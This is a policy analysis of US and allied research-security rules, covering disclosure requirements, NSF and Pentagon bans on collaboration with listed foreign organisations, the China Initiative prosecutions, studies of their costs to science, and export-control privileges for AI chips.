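The Association of American Universities' *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference* (2026) reports that six agencies, including the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and the Pentagon, now use common disclosure forms. Researchers list their appointments, grants and support in kind, such as equipment or staff paid for by others. Disclosing a foreign tie may only lead to questions, but hiding one can be a crime. In 2021 a jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying to federal investigators about his part in a Chinese talent programme, and of related tax offences. Prosecutors did not charge him with passing on secrets.

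The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 goes beyond disclosure and bars people in "malign" talent programmes from federally funded projects. A programme counts as malign if it meets two tests. First, it must offer something of value, such as pay, research money or a title, in return for at least one harmful commitment, for example handing over intellectual property without permission, recruiting others, hiding the contract, or signing a contract that the researcher cannot end. Second, its sponsor must be China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, an organisation based in one of those countries, or a university or programme on a Pentagon list. A Chinese university could therefore pay an American for a week of lectures without running a malign programme. The Act also directs agencies not to prohibit ordinary international collaboration.

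Since mid-2025, researchers who lead NSF projects have had to certify every year that they are not in a malign foreign talent recruitment programme, according to Marshall University's *NSF Malign Foreign Talent Recruitment Program (MFTRP) Certification Requirements*. Those who are in one cannot be senior or key personnel on a grant. Proposals submitted since 2 December 2025 must also include certification that all senior and key personnel have completed research-security training (NSF, 2025). Most agencies want the training done in the 12 months before the proposal.

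Universities must also report their own foreign income. Those with NSF grants must declare each year any gifts and contracts worth $50,000 or more from countries of concern. The Department of Education collects separate reports on foreign gifts and contracts, and Mayer Brown notes that the State Department began helping it review them in February 2026. By July the State Department was cracking down on universities that took money from organisations on government watch lists, according to CBS News' *Universities receive millions in funding from foreign entities*. Universities received at least $27.6 million from such organisations in the second half of 2025, according to a summary in the University of Regina's *Newsline Research Security* (2026). That is very little compared with the more than $100 billion that American universities spend on research each year.

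NSPM-33 also led to a plan to require security programmes at every institution that receives more than $50 million a year in federal research money. Each institution would have to train its staff, protect its networks, prepare people for work trips abroad and record those trips. White House guidelines of July 2024 gave agencies six months to submit plans and six more to put new policies into effect. Universities would then have up to 18 months to comply, so the timetable runs to January 2027 at the latest. In February 2026, AAU was still waiting for agencies to require the certification and for final guidelines on travel and cybersecurity.

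### From case-by-case review to a ban

Until recently, agencies judged researchers' foreign ties case by case. Under a 2023 policy, Pentagon staff checked every proposal for fundamental research against a matrix of risk factors, such as a researcher's foreign funding, and accepted it, refused it or asked for changes, which might have included a professor giving up a post in China. In June 2024, NSF announced a similar process, the TRUST framework, and began with quantum research.

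In 2026 both agencies moved towards a simpler test based on whether the partner is on a list. The Pentagon's latest matrix prohibits the use of Pentagon money for fundamental research with an organisation on any of 13 lists, or with equipment from such an organisation, according to *DoD, NSF update policies on restricted entities* (Washburn, 2026), a notice to researchers at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln. The three main lists are the Entity List, the "section 1260H" list of Chinese military companies, and the "section 1286" list of universities and talent programmes that the Pentagon considers a risk. In July 2026 the Pentagon added two of China's leading universities, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, to the section 1286 list.

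Washburn told researchers with Pentagon funding to find and end any such collaborations immediately. The Pentagon also forbids them from using AI models made by Anthropic, an American company, in connection with that funding. A machine-learning group could easily break this rule even if it has no foreign partners.

These restrictions come with more enforcement. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced a department-wide repository of risk reviews, automated vetting tools and more spot checks. Its order to 30 universities to review their foreign ties goes further than checks on individual projects because it puts all of a university's federal funding at risk.

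NSF matters more to most academic scientists, since it funds nearly every field outside medicine. It announced its own ban on 8 July 2026 in NSF's *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, a letter to the research community. NSF had concluded that no safeguards could make projects with listed organisations safe enough. The ban has three parts:

- Nobody may use NSF money for research in collaboration with a listed organisation or its employees.
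- Senior and key personnel may not hold a post at a listed organisation while the grant lasts.
- Nor may they receive research support from one.

The limits on posts and support apply to everything these researchers do during the grant, including work that NSF does not pay for. The limit on collaboration applies only to the funded research.

NSF named 12 restricted-party lists, according to Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*. The University of California, San Francisco, points out that the government drew them up under different laws and for different purposes. A listing that stopped a company from buying American parts can now also stop its engineers from joining a mathematics project. The lists include hundreds of leading Chinese universities and institutes, and the journal Science reported that the policy would rule out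 almost all NSF-funded work with Chinese scientists, according to the University of Regina. Science and Technology Daily, an official Chinese newspaper, objected to the policy in *NSF's China Entity Ban Risks Undermining Scientific Collaboration* (2026).

It is unclear when the ban will start, or whether it still will. NSF planned to introduce it when its new grant guidance took effect, in the financial year that began on 1 October 2026. But *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules* (Knott, 2026) reports that in mid-November NSF dropped its planned changes to the grant rules, which would have made grants easier to cancel and limited spending on publication fees. The ban on listed partners was to be introduced through that guidance, so NSF could drop it too or introduce it separately. Washburn reported in September that NSF had already begun to apply the restrictions in some reviews of proposals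 and awards, so they may affect researchers before the ban formally starts.

A broader proposal would cover grants from every federal agency. The White House budget office and 41 other agencies and departments published it on 29 May (Congressional Research Service, *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants*, 2026). One new section would forbid the use of grant money for collaborations with "covered" foreign organisations and countries, according to a summary by the law firm Feldesman, *OMB Announces Long-Awaited Substantial Changes to 2 C.F.R. Part 200 (Uniform Guidance)*. The proposal would also let political appointees approve grants and let agencies end them at any time (van Deelen, *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*, 2026). It drew more than 340,000 public comments. On 7 December it was still a proposal, and experts were warning that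 it would undercut peer review (McLean, *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say*, 2026).

### What Congress has added

Congress has used the annual defence acts to limit Pentagon-funded research. The act for 2025 barred Pentagon money for universities that conduct fundamental research with institutions on the section 1286 list, and the act for 2026 extended the restriction. Section 221 of the negotiated bill for 2027 would extend it again. Section 216 would write the Pentagon's research-security programme into permanent law. At present, a new defence secretary could withdraw many of the department's measures with a memorandum. Both chambers still had to vote on the bill's 8 December text, so neither section is law.

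The SAFE Research Act, a much harsher proposal that failed, would have denied federal science funding to researchers who had worked or co-authored papers with people affiliated with a "hostile foreign entity" in the previous five years. A lawful paper from 2022 could have made its author ineligible for a grant in 2026. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, sponsored the act, and the House included it in its version of the 2026 defence bill. Universities and many scientists opposed it, and negotiators left it out of the final law in December 2025.

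Moolenaar tried again in May 2026 with the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which went to the House science committee. A Senate version would forbid anyone with a federal research award to spend it on collaboration with a listed organisation or a person associated with one. This is milder than the SAFE Research Act because it restricts how researchers use a grant instead of punishing them for earlier papers. It is still very broad. A draft from the week before the House bill's introduction counted visiting appointments, joint supervision of students and access to datasets as collaboration, along with anything else an agency head chose to add.

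### How the fundamental research exclusion is narrowing

None of these measures changes the export regulation that contains the exclusion. A scientist who intends to publish can still discuss most results with a Chinese colleague without a licence. But agencies are narrowing the exclusion in practice by refusing to fund some of the research it protects.

Under a 1985 Reagan administration directive, the government was supposed to classify research that was too sensitive to share and leave the rest unrestricted. Mayer Brown notes that the directive allowed for exceptions in statutes, and Congress has made several, including the limits in the defence acts and an older law that restricts NASA's use of its funds for cooperation with China. The remaining restrictions come from grant conditions. Together they have created a middle category of research that anyone may read but not everyone may help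 produce. For example, an American group with Pentagon money cannot let a scientist in Harbin work on such research, though she can download the paper once it is published.

A collaborator or funder can gain more from a project than the published paper contains, so screening them can make sense even when the results will be public. But a list of universities is a crude safeguard, because it treats everyone at a university alike.

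The new conditions may also put the exclusion at risk. Researchers can lose it if they accept national-security restrictions on their work, and a promise to avoid listed partners looks like such a restriction. The Pentagon evidently doesn't think the promise has this effect, since it still calls the projects fundamental research. The condition also leaves researchers free to publish. A university would still be wise to get the funder's view in writing before it relies on the exclusion to share anything that would otherwise need a licence.

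Congress did not adopt an amendment to the 2026 defence bill that would have gone further. It would have made universities track certain Pentagon-funded researchers after they left and report any later work for designated foreign organisations to the Commerce Department. Mayer Brown expects export controls, grant management and research security to keep merging, so that more grants come with security plans and monitoring.

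### Britain, Canada, the European Union and Japan

Other governments take different approaches. Britain vets individuals, Canada checks technologies and affiliations together, the European Union mostly gives advice, and Japan relies on export licences.

| System | Main measures | Who decides | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS); National Security Act 2023; government advice | The Foreign Office on ATAS, courts on crimes, universities on most partnerships | No visa without ATAS clearance; up to life in prison for passing protected information to a foreign power |
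| Canada | A list of sensitive technologies and a list of named research organisations | Federal research funders | Refused application, loss of the grant, ban on applying |
| European Union | Council recommendation of May 2024; eligibility rules in EU research programmes | Member states, funders and universities | Nothing under the recommendation itself; funders can exclude a project |
| Japan | Export licences for controlled technology, including some transfers inside the country | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry | Fines, a ban on exporting, prison in serious cases |

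ATAS applies to postgraduates and researchers from most countries who want to work in Britain on subjects with possible military uses, which include AI. Nationals of the EU, the United States, Japan and some other allies are exempt. Applicants describe their planned research and background, and officials must clear them before they can apply for a visa. A student who later changes topic may have to apply again. The scheme can keep someone out of Britain, but it does not cover a British academic who works by email with a colleague abroad.

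Universities make most of the decisions about such work. Britain has no public list of forbidden partners like the American ones, so MI5's alert about a single Chinese funder was unusually important. The National Security Act created offences of assisting a foreign intelligence service and of foreign interference. Foreign interference carries a maximum sentence of 14 years and can cover a foreign state's use of threats or deception to make a scholar drop a subject.

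In a February 2026 press release, *Intelligence agencies provide briefings on foreign interference*, the UK government announced £3 million for measures to help universities resist foreign interference. They include a route for university leaders to report concerns directly to the government and the security services. The government also published guidance for staff and students and promised to consult universities on an advisory service. These measures leave decisions to universities, which suits large institutions with specialist staff better than small ones.

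The EU's recommendation leaves even more to others, because research security is largely a national responsibility. The Council of the EU, where member governments meet, asked those governments to set up advice services and funders to make applicants consider security risks. It wanted these checks to be proportionate and not to single out countries by name. The EU's own research programme, Horizon Europe, however, has excluded organisations established in China from its "innovation actions", which bring research close to the market. In October 2025 the European Commission announced plans for a European centre of expertise on research security and a shared platform for checking partners. The Netherlands has drafted a law that would go further by requiring screening of individual researchers in sensitive fields.

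Since May 2022, researchers in Japan have needed a licence to share controlled technology even with a resident if that person is under strong foreign influence, for instance because at least a quarter of their income comes from a foreign government. Before that, researchers could share such technology freely with most foreign colleagues who had a job in Japan or had stayed for six months, because export law treated them as residents. The new rule can apply to a foreign student in Tokyo who lives on a government scholarship from home, or to a Japanese professor with a well-paid second job abroad. Basic scientific research is exempt, as in the United States.

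### A visiting scholar from Harbin

Suppose a machine-learning group has a public grant to develop a cheaper way to train language models. The group's leader wants to host a scholar from Harbin Institute of Technology for a year and publish a paper with him. The scholar would stay on the institute's payroll. The institute is on the US Entity List, and Canada named it on its own list in 2024.

If the Pentagon funds an American group's project, the university has to turn the scholar down or move him to work that the Pentagon does not fund.

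If an NSF grant funds the research, whether the scholar can visit depends on a ban whose start date is unknown. As announced, the ban would rule out the visit because he is an employee of a listed organisation and would work on the funded research. Until it takes effect, the university could argue that nothing forbids the visit, but NSF might still raise it when reviewing the group's next proposal. It would be sensible for the university to ask NSF in writing before inviting him.

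The group could instead pay for the visit with a charity's money and give the scholar a separate project. NSF would ban collaboration only on the research it funds, so this could work if the two projects were separate. They might not be if he used the same unpublished code and attended the same weekly meetings. The leader would still have to disclose him as in-kind support, because somebody else pays him to work in the group. NSF could also treat his salary as research support from a listed organisation, and it would ban such support whatever project he worked on.

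A joint paper might cause trouble even if he never visited. NSF has not defined "collaboration", and Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026), a law firm's briefing, warns that it could include joint publications, visiting scholars and shared data. Papers are also easy to check. In February 2026, two committee chairmen wrote to NASA and the FBI about a Stanford professor's Chinese ties. They pointed out that about 58 of the professor's papers acknowledged Energy Department support, and that 31 of those were joint work with a centre on the Entity List. The chairmen alleged a possible violation, which a count of papers cannot prove, but an acknowledgement that names both an NSF grant and a Harbin address would also raise the question of a violation.

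The leader and a university official would both have to certify that the next proposal complied. They could lose the grant over a mistake. A false certification could also lead to a case under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its loss from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. Steptoe explains that "knowingly" includes recklessly, so the university can't protect itself by never looking up the scholar's employer. The firm advises universities to send all NSF applications through a central office instead of letting professors prepare them on their own.

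Export law would be the easier part, because the group intends to publish its training method. The group would still have to keep him away from any controlled technology on loan to the laboratory, and check the export rules before sending unpublished software or equipment to Harbin.

Under a 2020 presidential proclamation, the State Department refuses visas to many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's policy of sharing civilian technology with the military. Officials do not publish a full list of those institutions, but Harbin is an obvious candidate because of its links to the defence industry, so a researcher from there may be refused a visa.

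If the group is in Montreal, its funder asks different questions. Canada's three federal research councils and its main fund for research equipment have applied a common policy since May 2024. The funder would refuse the grant if the answer to both of these questions were yes:

1. Does the project aim to advance a sensitive technology? The government lists 11 areas, and AI is one of them. A new training method would advance AI. A project that used an existing model to count birds in photographs would only be using it, so it would pass.
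2. Does anyone working on the project have a current affiliation with a named organisation, or receive money or support in kind from one? The list of January 2024 had about 100 organisations in China, Iran and Russia.

The group fails on both counts. Researchers with a named role in the application must sign a statement that they comply, so the leader could not honestly include the scholar. She also could not add him after winning the grant, because she is responsible for her team's compliance until the grant ends. The funder could withdraw the money or bar her from applying again.

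She would face fewer restrictions than an American colleague in some other respects. She could use the same public money to host him on a bird-counting project, whereas the American bans apply to every subject. Canadian export controls generally apply when technology leaves the country, so she would not need an export permit to show him dual-use technology in her laboratory, although separate rules restrict access to military goods. She would need to check whether she needed a permit before emailing files about that technology to Harbin.

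The two systems also differ if the scholar resigns from Harbin before he travels. Canada's policy applies to current affiliations, so he could join the Montreal group if Harbin no longer supported him. NSF's announced ban also refers to employees, so it might not apply to him once he resigns. But the American visa rule covers people who used to work at such institutions, so he could still be refused entry.

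## Do research-security rules work, and what do they cost?

Research-security rules work if fewer secrets reach foreign states and legitimate science continues much as before. Publication and grant records show what happens to the science, but prevented leaks are harder to count because they leave no trace.

Officials therefore often count their own activity. The FBI's director said in a Justice Department review, republished by the USC US-China Institute, that the bureau was opening a China-related counterintelligence case nearly every ten hours, or almost 900 a year. That number could rise because spying increased, agents looked harder, or they opened weaker cases. Lists of known incidents have a similar problem. About three-quarters of the 152 incidents in CSIS's *Survey of Suspected Chinese Linked Espionage in the United States since 2000* (2022) date from 2010 or later, but CSIS warns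 that this may partly reflect more public reporting.

The cost of a successful theft is easier to estimate than the effect of security rules. Kao and Tadepalli (2026), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, compiled 164 publicly disclosed incidents against US firms. Revenue and research spending at the firms that lost secrets fell by roughly 40 per cent within five years. They did not fall in this way at firms where the theft failed, such as the paint company Valspar, whose employee was arrested before he could deliver the files. This suggests that the thefts caused the damage, and that thieves were not simply choosing firms already in decline. But disclosed cases are probably among the more serious ones, and the study does not measure how many thefts a rule for universities prevents.

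### The China Initiative

The fullest test so far is the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department ran from November 2018 to February 2022. The department told prosecutors to give priority to Chinese economic espionage, including in universities, but the initiative created no new offences. By December 2021 prosecutors had charged at least 150 defendants in 77 cases, according to an MIT Technology Review analysis that AAJA Voices cites. Nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. The magazine found that courts had convicted only about a quarter of the defendants, although some of the others were awaiting trial or out of reach abroad.

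Some of the cases involved serious spying. In 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of plotting to steal aircraft-engine technology. But many of the cases against academics alleged only that they hid jobs or money they had received from China. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 150 academic scientists were openly investigated and about two dozen of them faced criminal charges.

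These disclosure cases often failed. The Harvard chemist Charles Lieber was convicted, but a judge acquitted the first academic to go to trial, Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee, after the jury could not agree. Franklin Tao, a University of Kansas chemist, was convicted at trial in April 2022 of three counts of fraud and one of making a false statement. The judge threw out the fraud convictions a few months later, and ABC News' *Court voids last conviction of Kansas researcher* reported in 2024 that an appeals court had reversed the remaining one.

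### The case against Gang Chen

On 14 January 2021, federal agents arrested Gang Chen, a naturalised US citizen and former head of mechanical engineering at MIT. According to the Department of Justice's *MIT Professor Indicted on Charges Relating to Grant Fraud*, he had failed to tell the Department of Energy about contracts, appointments and awards from Chinese organisations. The indictment contained two counts of wire fraud, one of failing to report a foreign bank account and one of making a false statement in a tax return. None of the charges was for stealing or passing on secrets. Chen pleaded not guilty.

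To prove grant fraud, prosecutors had to show that Gang Chen's omissions were "material", meaning they could have influenced the decision to fund him. Press reports in January 2022 said Energy Department officials had told prosecutors that he was not obliged to list the ties he had omitted, and that the department would not have withheld the money over them. In the Department of Justice's *Statement from U.S. Attorney Rachael S. Rollins*, the chief federal prosecutor in Massachusetts cited new information about materiality and said her office could no longer meet its burden of proof. A judge dismissed the case on 20 January, according to The Tech's *Grant fraud case against mechanical engineering professor Gang Chen dismissed* (2022).

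By then Chen's laboratory had closed and his research group had dispersed. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that he has since moved from semiconductor research to fluid dynamics. The prosecution did not establish any leak, and the United States lost a specialist's work in a field it considers strategic.

### Why the programme ended

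A month after the dismissal, Matthew Olsen, head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, closed the programme. In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) said that genuine security concerns had driven the cases, but that grouping them under one label had created a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He also accepted that the prosecutions could discourage scientists. His division would now supervise academic cases and consider whether the researcher had meant to deceive, whether the omission was material and whether it had any connection to national or economic security. Chen's case would probably have failed this test at the start. Researchers who corrected their own disclosures would be less likely to face charges.

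Defenders of the programme point out that its focus on China matched the evidence. The Department of Justice (2021) said that about 80 per cent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. Olsen himself credited the initiative with drawing attention to the threat. The initiative may also have persuaded some professors to declare a foreign job or give it up, an effect that conviction counts would miss.

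Holden Thorp, the editor of the Science journals, took the opposite view. In *The China Initiative must end* (2022), he wrote that there was very little evidence, if any, of trade secrets reaching China prematurely. That is too sweeping for the whole programme, which included real thefts, but it fairly describes the academic disclosure cases. An analyst quoted in Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022) wanted the department to handle research integrity and espionage separately, which is roughly what happened. A year later, the law firm Dechert found that prosecutors were still pursuing espionage and trade-secret theft but had abandoned some of the more technical cases. They charged Linwei Ding, the Google engineer, two years after the initiative ended.

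### Fear among scientists

Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at US universities. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 65 per cent worried about collaborating with China and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more, usually because they feared legal liability for a mistake on a form.

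These figures are probably too high for the whole population. The sample was not random, and frightened people had more reason to answer. The survey was also conducted for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to Chen's arrest, and was under way when his case collapsed. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the likely biases exaggerate the harm.

Also, not all scientists who think about leaving do so. Using the affiliations on 2.3 million papers, the same team found that by 2018 the number of Chinese-origin scientists returning to China each year was already three to five times its 2005–2010 level. The number then rose faster in most fields, but returnees were still a very small share of the Chinese-American scientific workforce.

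### Comparing exposed and unexposed researchers

Several teams have tried to isolate the effect of political pressure with a method called difference-in-differences. It compares how two groups changed:

effect = change in the exposed group − change in the comparison group

Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, applied it to investigations by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which began in 2018. The exposed group was 35,140 US life scientists who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014. The comparison group was 78,086 who had published only with colleagues in other foreign countries. Citations fell in both groups, because newer papers have had less time to collect them. On a logarithmic scale the falls were 0.96 and 0.87:

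−0.96 − (−0.87) = −0.09, or about 9 per cent

After adjustments for ethnicity and earlier productivity, the estimate was about 10 per cent. The number of papers barely changed.

Three other teams used the same approach. Li and colleagues followed the grants of US scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues. Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, studied students and researchers with Chinese names. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Isolation?*, looked at the effects in China.

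| Study | Sample | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 35,140 US life scientists with Chinese co-authors; 78,086 with other foreign co-authors | About 2% fewer life-science papers, 10% fewer citations |
| Li and colleagues | 6,926 US scientists with Chinese co-authors; 13,685 similar scientists without | 17.5% less federal funding a year |
| Flynn and colleagues | CVs of 129,223 doctoral students, plus publication records | Ethnically Chinese students 15% less likely to enter US doctoral programmes; ethnically Chinese researchers in the US 8–11% less productive |
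| Aghion and colleagues | Researchers in China with US co-authors, compared with those with European ones | 6% fewer citations, about 9% fewer papers in top journals |

The method assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the investigations. Jia and colleagues support this by showing that the gap opened in 2019, after the investigations began and before the pandemic. They cannot tell whether the exposed scientists did weaker work or others became less willing to cite them. They also cannot separate the effects of the NIH investigations from those of the China Initiative, which began the same year as the investigations.

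Many of the effects that Flynn and colleagues found began around 2016, two years before either campaign, and extended to ethnically Chinese scientists with no professional ties to China. They conclude that perceived hostility matters more than any formal policy. In the survey by Xie and colleagues, 67 per cent of the respondents who felt unsafe blamed government investigations and 65 per cent blamed anti-Asian hate and violence. So research-security rules probably caused only part of the damage, and repealing them might not undo it.

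The funding gap is also hard to interpret because agencies may have rejected more proposals or scientists may have submitted fewer. Many affected scientists changed subjects, which reduced their losses on average but did not protect scientists who were of Asian descent, early in their careers or in the most sensitive fields. By the end of 2021, 8 per cent of the exposed group had stopped publishing, compared with 5 per cent of the others. The losses were concentrated in areas including engineering and computing.

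### Did the pressure slow China down?

Aghion and colleagues estimate that Chinese researchers would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021, instead of 60,000, if collaboration with Americans had not declined. The loss per affected researcher was similar in both countries, but more researchers were affected in China. Supporters of restrictions might count China's losses as a success, but its output kept rising along its earlier trend. Flynn and colleagues found little or no loss among China-based scientists who had relied on American research, perhaps because it is easier to keep reading and citing American papers than to keep writing papers with Americans.

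Fewer citations in China don't necessarily mean better security, either. The lost papers came from science in general, and weakening research in a field like cancer doesn't protect American weapons.

The most direct evidence on AI is a conference draft, *The Securitization of Science* (Wagner, 2026). In computer-science papers with authors in China, security-sensitive words became less common in titles and abstracts, while they became more common worldwide. Wagner thinks researchers kept their collaborations but described them differently, although word counts alone cannot rule out that some changed topics. If Wagner is right, the rules made joint work more troublesome without stopping it in sensitive areas, and officials who search for risky papers by keyword will find fewer of them.

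### Where AI researchers train and work

The United States depends on Chinese-educated researchers more in AI than in most fields. In 2022, 47 per cent of top AI researchers had first degrees from China, according to figures cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Most of those who moved to America seem to have stayed. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, traced 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had worked at US institutions in 2019 and found 87 still there.

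Some prominent researchers left the United States. Song-Chun Zhu, who directed a computer-vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, announced in 2019 that he would return to China, and went on to run Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Chinese universities were also offering money and prestige, so his move cannot be attributed to American pressure alone.

*Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) counted 1,078 US computer science professors of Chinese descent and found that about half had joined after 2018. It took this as a sign that older colleagues had been driven out. The evidence is weak because the count covers only current professors, and rapid hiring in a booming field would produce the same pattern.

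China also needs American training less than it once did. A 2025 study from Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's models had never studied or worked outside China.

### Who gains from openness?

The argument for openness is that the host country keeps most of the people it trains. American universities awarded about 34,000 science and engineering doctorates in 2020. Xie and colleagues report that 17 per cent went to students from China and that about 87 per cent of such graduates stay:

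34,000 × 0.17 × 0.87 ≈ 5,000 scientists a year

If enrolment fell by the 15 per cent that Flynn and colleagues estimate, the United States would lose roughly 750 students each year. The China Initiative charged about two dozen academic scientists in total.

The United States may benefit even from scientists who train there and then leave. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025) found that departure rates were higher in AI than in most fields, but that patents by American inventors still cited the leavers' research far more than patents by inventors in the countries they moved to. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, examined 1,485 spies identified in the United States between 1990 and 2019, of whom 583 were born in the country. It judged the danger of espionage too small to justify a ban on immigration from China, but large enough to keep excluding likely spies.

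The counterargument is that averages are the wrong measure for military technology. Patent citations show commercial use, and thousands of useful civilian papers might not make up for one method that helps a rival's air force find its targets. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington technology-policy think tank, accepts that the movement of talent is legitimate and even beneficial, but argues that China also disguises technology transfer as collaboration. This is a good reason to guard military AI work closely, but a weaker reason to restrict a whole university. If a rule frightens a specialist into moving to Beijing, China gains much more than it would from a joint paper.

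### Guarding less, more strictly

A narrower system would strictly control staff, data and publication for a small number of projects and leave the rest alone. Kao and Tadepalli offer some support for this. They found that losses were largest where firms highly valued what was stolen, and in industries that spend little on research, which suggests that the worst thefts involve established technology that is hard to replace. AI companies spend heavily on research, so a stolen method may soon lose its commercial value, though it could remain useful to an army for much longer.

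Someone would also have to identify the sensitive projects in advance. That is easier for a targeting system than for a general training method, which may look harmless until somebody adapts it. If Flynn and colleagues are right that hostility spreads well beyond the people a policy targets, a narrow rule announced in threatening language could still drive away researchers it does not cover.

None of these studies compares a narrow rule with a broad one. Canada's grant policy may provide a test, because it covers only sensitive technologies. If narrow rules do less damage, papers co-written by Canadian researchers and the organisations on Canada's list should have become rarer in AI since May 2024, but not in subjects such as ecology.

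## What makes a country or company a trusted partner in export rules?

Governments and companies that pay for chip tracking, customer checks and research security often hope for easier access to advanced chips in return. US export law offers separate privileges, some for countries and some for companies, each with its own conditions, rather than a single "trusted partner" status. Holding one privilege does not guarantee another. Singapore, for instance, has long been in a country group that qualifies for certain licence exemptions, but since November 2026 most buyers there have needed a licence for advanced AI chips.

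### Country groups

The oldest privilege is being listed in Group A. The group's first four columns mostly show which countries belong to the international regimes that coordinate controls on weapons and dual-use goods. BIS uses its own judgement to choose the countries in the other two columns, A:5 and A:6.

Exporters can use a licence exception called Strategic Trade Authorization to send many sensitive goods to A:5 countries without applying to BIS for each sale. The buyer must first sign a statement accepting the conditions, which include not passing the goods on in breach of US rules. For some military goods, the buyer must also agree to a US inspection. A:6 countries, including Singapore and Israel, can receive a shorter list of goods this way.

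For AI chips, this exception matters less than whether exports to a country need a licence at all. Under the October 2023 rules, exports to most of Group D needed one unless the country was also in A:5 or A:6. Israel is in both D and A:6, so exports to it were exempt. BIS can also exclude chips from the benefits of a country's group status, as it did when it moved the United Arab Emirates to A:5.

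For importing chips, avoiding US suspicion helps a country more than earning US approval. Many countries have neither privileges nor restrictions. Kenya, for example, has never been in the favoured group A:5, but a Kenyan company can generally import H100s without a licence because Kenya isn't in a restricted group either. A buyer in Singapore now needs a licence, even though Singapore has better standing than Kenya.

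### Matching American controls

In September 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which had just imposed worldwide licence requirements on quantum computers, some chip-making equipment and the technology for the newest type of transistor, created a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls (IEC). If a country adopts equivalent controls on one of these items, BIS can add the country to a published list, and exporters can then send that item there without a licence. Britain and Japan were among the first to qualify. The reasoning is that Japan's own officials would stop a quantum computer from being re-exported to China, so requiring an American licence to ship it to Japan would add little.

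Countries qualify item by item. One that controls quantum computers but not a particular etching machine gets the exemption only for quantum computers.

Of the current rules, this one comes closest to a written bargain in which a country copies American controls and gets easier access to technology. But it doesn't cover the chips in 3A090, so a government could match every American control and its data-centre operators would still gain nothing under the rule.

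BIS offered a similar reward in December 2024, when it extended its controls to more foreign-made chip-making machines bound for China. It exempted machines exported from about 30 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, that it expected to apply comparable controls. South Korea and Taiwan were not on that list. BIS can still restrict individual companies in a trusted country. Holland & Knight (2024), a law firm, noted that the 140 organisations BIS added to the Entity List that month were in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

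### Validated end users

A validated end user is a company that BIS has checked in advance, so that suppliers can ship it approved items without a separate licence for each delivery. The programme began in 2007 with companies in China. It is useful mainly where BIS trusts a company more than the country where it operates. A committee from several departments considers whether the company's work is civilian, whether it has obeyed export rules and whether it will let US officials visit. The committee must agree unanimously to admit a company but can remove one by majority vote.

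A company can lose validated status even if it keeps its promises. In 2025 BIS withdrew the status from the Chinese factories of TSMC and two South Korean chip makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, effective at the end of the year. BIS had not accused them of diverting anything. It objected that foreign companies had a privilege in China that most of their American competitors lacked. The factories then had to rely on ordinary licences.

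BIS added a version for data centres in the autumn of 2024. In outline, it worked like this:

1. The operator applied for a particular site and listed the chips it wanted, its owners, and its current and expected customers.
2. It described the site's physical protection, such as guards and restricted rooms, and its defences against hackers.
3. It explained how it screened staff and customers and how it trained employees in export rules.
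4. US agencies reviewed the application, could inspect the site and sought assurances from the host government.
5. If they approved it, exporters could ship the listed chips to that site. The operator had to keep records, report regularly to BIS and admit inspectors.

These conditions guard against several kinds of loss. Good records and inspections make it harder to move chips out of the building, customer checks make it harder to rent them through an intermediary, and staff screening and network security help protect any model weights stored there. Meeting the conditions takes money and specialist staff, which favours large operators.

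The data-centre version may no longer exist. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), a newsletter article for investors, says the November 2026 rule removed it. Repealing the AI Diffusion Rule would not have required this, because the data-centre version predates that rule by a few months. If Gayed is right, a foreign operator with excellent security can now use that security only as an argument in an ordinary licence application.

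Other company privileges are more specialised. Besides the approved status for chip designers, BIS has kept a licence exception for "advanced compute manufacturing", according to Morrison Foerster. It covers companies that develop, produce or store controlled chips, so it can help a factory that assembles servers but not a cloud company that wants to run them.

### Agreements and alliances

Governments can also negotiate for access, offering investment as well as security commitments. The AI agreements that the United States has signed since 2025 are mostly frameworks or memoranda that record what each side intends to do. According to the White House, under the May 2025 agreement with the United Arab Emirates, the Emirates would bring their national-security rules closer to America's, guard against diversion, and invest in American data centres at least as large as the ones they built at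 home.

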